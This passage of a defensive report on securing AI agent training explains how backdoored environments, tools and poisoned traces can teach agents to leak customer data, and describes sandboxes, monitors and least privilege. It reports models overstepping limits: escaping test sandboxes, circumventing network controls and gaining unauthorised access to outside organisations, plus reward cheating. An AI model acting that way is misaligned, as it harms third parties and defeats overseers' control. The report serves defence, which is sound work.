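| Customers and company systems | A finished agent whose backdoor activates | Few permissions, a short list of permitted addresses, human approval of risky tool calls |

### Running a supplied environment

The shop's practice environment for returns and exchanges comes as a container of code that the shop did not write. If the container runs on the same machine as the training programs without being isolated from them, that code could read cloud keys, as the LiteLLM malware did, or overwrite the grader.

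The most common precaution, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is to start each run in a fresh container from a known image and destroy the container afterward. The developer also controls the container's network access, file writes and processes. Destroying the container removes any altered files or leftover programs, but malicious code in the image itself comes back with every new container.

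Containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let code in one container affect the others. A microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, isolates code better but uses more memory and starts more slowly. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that offers both. One of DeepSeek's servers can hold up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs, so at full capacity microVMs need four times as many servers. DeepSeek uses containers mainly for software engineering and recommends microVMs for security-sensitive tasks.

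The platform also separates the sandboxes from the GPU servers that run the training code. Every command and reply between the two networks passes through a single gateway. Each sandbox has its own list of permitted destinations, so a task might be able to install packages from PyPI but not from npm, the JavaScript equivalent. The training program can change the list during a run, so a container could download its packages and then lose access before the agent starts work.

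A permitted destination can still deliver malware. A container that fetched the newest LiteLLM from PyPI during the March attack would have received the malware through an approved channel. A developer who waited a day before installing any new version would have avoided both the March and the October malware.

The sandbox should also contain no sensitive data. Anthropic now asks the partners that run its security tests to keep the keys for its models outside the test environment. A program outside the sandbox can add the key to each request, so the code inside never has access to it. Real customer records should be kept out too, since an environment where agents practise handling returns works just as well with invented customers.

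Discarding a container after each run offers less protection when later runs restore a saved state. At DeepSeek, agents build many training environments by working in a sandbox and saving its state, which later runs restore. Anything that entered the sandbox during construction is then present in every copy. Huang and colleagues use separate accounts for building and running environments, and delete leftover data before saving, mainly to keep reference answers from the agent in training. Detecting a malicious program installed during construction would require a separate check.

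It is unclear how well these barriers resist a determined attacker. Huang and colleagues measured the platform's speed and memory use, not its security, and write that their access controls address only part of the problem. *The Missing Half* (2026), a study of safety risks during training, found that several open-source programs for reinforcement learning on code use no sandbox. It adds that developers may deliberately relax restrictions when the training needs tools.

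### Internet access that nobody knew about

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its security-test environments lacked a barrier it thought they had. Nobody had planted a backdoor in them, but Anthropic had relied on the settings of the outside company that built them, as a laboratory might with a purchased training environment.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the supplier, Irregular. In six runs, models reached real systems on the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

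The discovery took several steps:

- **21 July.** OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.
- **23 July.** Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day.
- **24 July.** It had found all three incidents.
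- **27 July.** It notified Irregular and the three organisations. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything.
- **August.** While assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed. They contained a fourth incident.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the earliest incident dated from April, but the fourth was from January, so it went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic says it used an AI agent for the first search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million (about 2%), and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater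 severity.

Reading transcripts was a slow way to find this fault, because only six of the 141,006 runs were affected and a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including one. Trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment would have revealed the connection at once. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests, or monitoring the tests live, would have helped expose the problem sooner.

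The same supplier built the environments in all four incidents. Ofonagoro (2026) writes in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at three laboratories reportedly shared a testing vendor. If so, one supplier's mistake can affect several laboratories at once, as the breach at Mercor did.

In OpenAI's incident, by contrast, a sandbox was in place but failed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models circumvented the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Developers therefore have to check that a barrier is in place and also plan for it to fail.

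### Changes at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own, while it added more layers. One new layer is a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal security tests to stronger sandboxes.

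The company also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* quotes the company as saying the pauses were meant to give it time to deploy live monitoring and harden its sandboxes. In the training environments, the company used a version of the classifier modified so that training would not reward the model for evading it. By the end of August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review and others for an updated classifier.

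Partners that test models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards now have to follow a set of rules:

- The environment has no internet access by default, and the partner verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the tests begin, the model itself looks for weaknesses in the sandbox under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- The partner confirms that the task has a solution, because agents look for other routes when it has none.
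- The prompt states which systems are in scope, and phrases limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment.
- A monitor watches each run and ends it if the model goes out of scope.

These rules would catch many accidental connections and some deliberate ones. They apply to companies that test models, so they may not cover those that sell training environments. A malicious seller would also have little reason to open an internet connection, since a backdoor does not need one.

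OpenAI made similar changes, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls designed so that one compromised program is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. That is a considerable burden for a large laboratory and may be too much for a small one.

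### Controlling what enters the training data

A sandbox around the teacher does not help if the teacher can still visit a page that an attacker controls. Developers can avoid live pages by copying a website once and collecting all their traces on the copy. A malicious site owner can then affect the traces only through text that was on the site when it was copied. Developers can also search the copy for malicious text before the teacher sees it, and remove advertisements and customer reviews, which strangers can write.

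A copy of a web page preserves any malicious instruction that was on the original. A site that shows altered pages to automated browsers may also show them to the copying program, so a developer could compare the copy with the page an ordinary visitor sees. A company that buys its copies from a vendor is trusting another outsider in place of the site's owner.

The shop could quarantine a new environment by running the package on a few hundred tasks and storing the traces apart from its approved data until somebody has examined them. To test the compliance-logging tool, it could run every task twice, once with the real tool and once with a simple replacement that only returns "logged". The teacher's choices vary between runs, but if it repeatedly sends customer details to an outside address with the real tool and never with the replacement, the tool is the likely cause. Quarantine also gives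 others time to find a fault, although a subtle backdoor, unlike the March malware, would not crash anybody's computer.

Limiting how much data comes from any one source might help, since Boisvert and colleagues found no effect from 40 altered shop traces. With a limit of 40 traces per source, however, collecting 4,000 would require at least 100 sources. The limit would also not protect against an attack through a shared tool, because one tool can affect every run.

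Graders need separate protection. Huang and colleagues describe how training programs calculate rewards from signals such as a program's exit code, its printed output or the share of tests that pass. Supplier code that runs in the same container as the tests could falsify these signals without touching the grader's file. The shop could instead copy the agent's finished work into a clean container and run the tests there. Any change to the grader should be approved by someone other than the person who wrote it, from an account the writer cannot use.

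Anthropic had already tightened this kind of control before the July incidents, because of faulty rewards and exposed reasoning in its training. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, the teams that owned the environments tested and repaired them, and every repaired environment had to pass a rebuilt review before being used in training again. Rewards and environments now have to follow an agreed specification, which includes technical measures against accidentally grading the model's private reasoning.

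A supplier's updates would also have to pass this kind of review, which makes it harder to swap a harmless environment for a malicious one after the first inspection. But reviewers at Anthropic wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings, so the company is tightening the criteria for dismissing them. These measures were also meant for accidental faults, not deliberate ones.

### Traces and rewards have to leave the sandbox

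Training requires data from the environment. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which trains coding agents, runs every attempt in a fresh sandbox, but the completed traces and rewards then pass into a store of training data and can carry a backdoor with them.

Suppose the shop runs the faulty package 2.4 in the best sandbox available, with its own kernel, no internet access, no keys and invented customers:

1. The teacher obeys the altered tool's instruction to send the customer's details to an outside server. The sandbox blocks the connection, so nothing leaves, and the details were invented anyway.
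2. The teacher still completes the return and earns the reward. The sandbox destroys the container, but the trace, which includes the attempted leak, goes to the training store as planned.
3. Fine-tuning teaches the student to attempt the same call. The finished agent works with real customers, on a network that may allow the connection.

The sandbox has blocked a harmless leak, but the training data still contains an example that teaches a harmful one. The shop could use the sandbox's log of blocked connections to discard every trace in which the teacher tried to reach an unlisted address, and then look for the cause. This would not catch malicious actions that take place entirely inside the environment, such as a refund that the shop's policy forbids.

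The Daze attack would work the same on a computer with no network connection, since an altered simulator only has to return observations to the agent.

Limiting how much data leaves the sandbox would not help either. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the 200 poisoned prompts produced 8,000 attempts, each with a reward of 0 or 1, so the rewards came to only one kilobyte, although the prompts also mattered. Accidental faults also reach the model through rewards. Anthropic says its training typically runs in sandboxes isolated from its production systems, but this isolation does not correct a reward for cheating.

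Further training in a trusted, sealed environment may not remove a backdoor that came from earlier data. Boisvert and colleagues tested this on their shop agent in a side experiment to their main fine-tuning pipeline. They started from the model trained on data with 5% poisoned traces and trained it further with GRPO on 200 clean retail tasks, rewarding only task completion. After three passes over the tasks, task success had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%.

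### Limiting what the finished agent can do

A backdoor may survive every earlier check, but the developer can still limit the damage it does. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft advises companies to give agents that might contain a backdoor only the permissions they need, and to run any code those agents write in isolated sandboxes. Microsoft also advises restricting the agents' outbound traffic and having a person approve high-impact tool calls, such as those that run commands or change permissions.

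Some products already isolate agents or limit what they can do without approval. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, describes how coding agents like Codex run each task in a separate cloud sandbox with network restrictions. The permission settings in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, range from letting it work on its own to requiring the user to approve every tool call.

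Boisvert and colleagues tested guardrail models against their backdoors but not network restrictions, so we have to infer the effect of those restrictions from how the attack works. The shop's assistant needs to reach the order database and perhaps a payment service. If the network blocks everything else, the leak fails. The backdoored agent would still attempt the leak almost every time it saw the trigger, and the shop would learn from the first blocked attempt that something was wrong.

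Web agents are harder to restrict because visiting unfamiliar sites is part of their work. In another experiment, Boisvert and colleagues planted a backdoor that sent the web agent to a site the attacker controlled. The backdoor worked in 69% of cases, and the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. A list of permitted sites would have stopped the attack, but an assistant that searches the whole web cannot be limited to a short list.

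Blocking the network also doesn't stop the agent from using its approved tools. Boisvert and colleagues name harms other than a leak, and the table lists measures the shop could take against them.

| Harmful action | Does blocking outside addresses stop it? | Possible limit in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Sending records to an outside server | Yes | A list of permitted addresses |
| Emailing private data through an approved mail tool | No | The mail tool writes only to the customer in the conversation |
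| Deleting data | No | The assistant has no delete tool, and the shop keeps backups |
| Changing permissions without authorisation | No | Only staff accounts can change permissions |
| Taking over a customer's account | No | Changes to contact details need confirmation through the old address |

The tool server has to enforce these limits. The backdoor changes how the model responds to what it reads, so it can make the model ignore written instructions that forbid an action.

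Least privilege also limits the harm from each activation. In τ-bench, an assistant that can look up any customer could in principle read all 500 records in one conversation. If the tool server instead verified the customer's identity at the start, through a check the model does not control, and then allowed access only to that customer's records, a backdoor could expose only one customer per conversation.

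Human approval takes a lot of time when it covers too many actions. If the assistant handles 100,000 conversations with one database change each, and a person takes 30 seconds to check a change, the checks take about 833 hours. Checking only the riskiest 1% takes about eight hours. The shop then has to decide in advance which changes are risky, and an attacker who knows the rule can choose an action just below the threshold for review. For example, many small refunds might pass unless the shop also limits the assistant's total daily refunds.

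The person approving a call also has to see the call itself, because the agent's description may leave out the harmful part, as Codex's did in NVIDIA's test. An AI judge could screen calls first, but the GPT-5 judges in the shop experiment either missed most attacks or stopped many legitimate tasks.

A coding agent has the same weakness as a training environment, because its product has to leave the sandbox. Network restrictions on the agent would not apply to its code once that code ran on a company's servers. The company would have to review and test the code before merging it, and restrict what the finished program can do, as it would with code from an unknown contributor.
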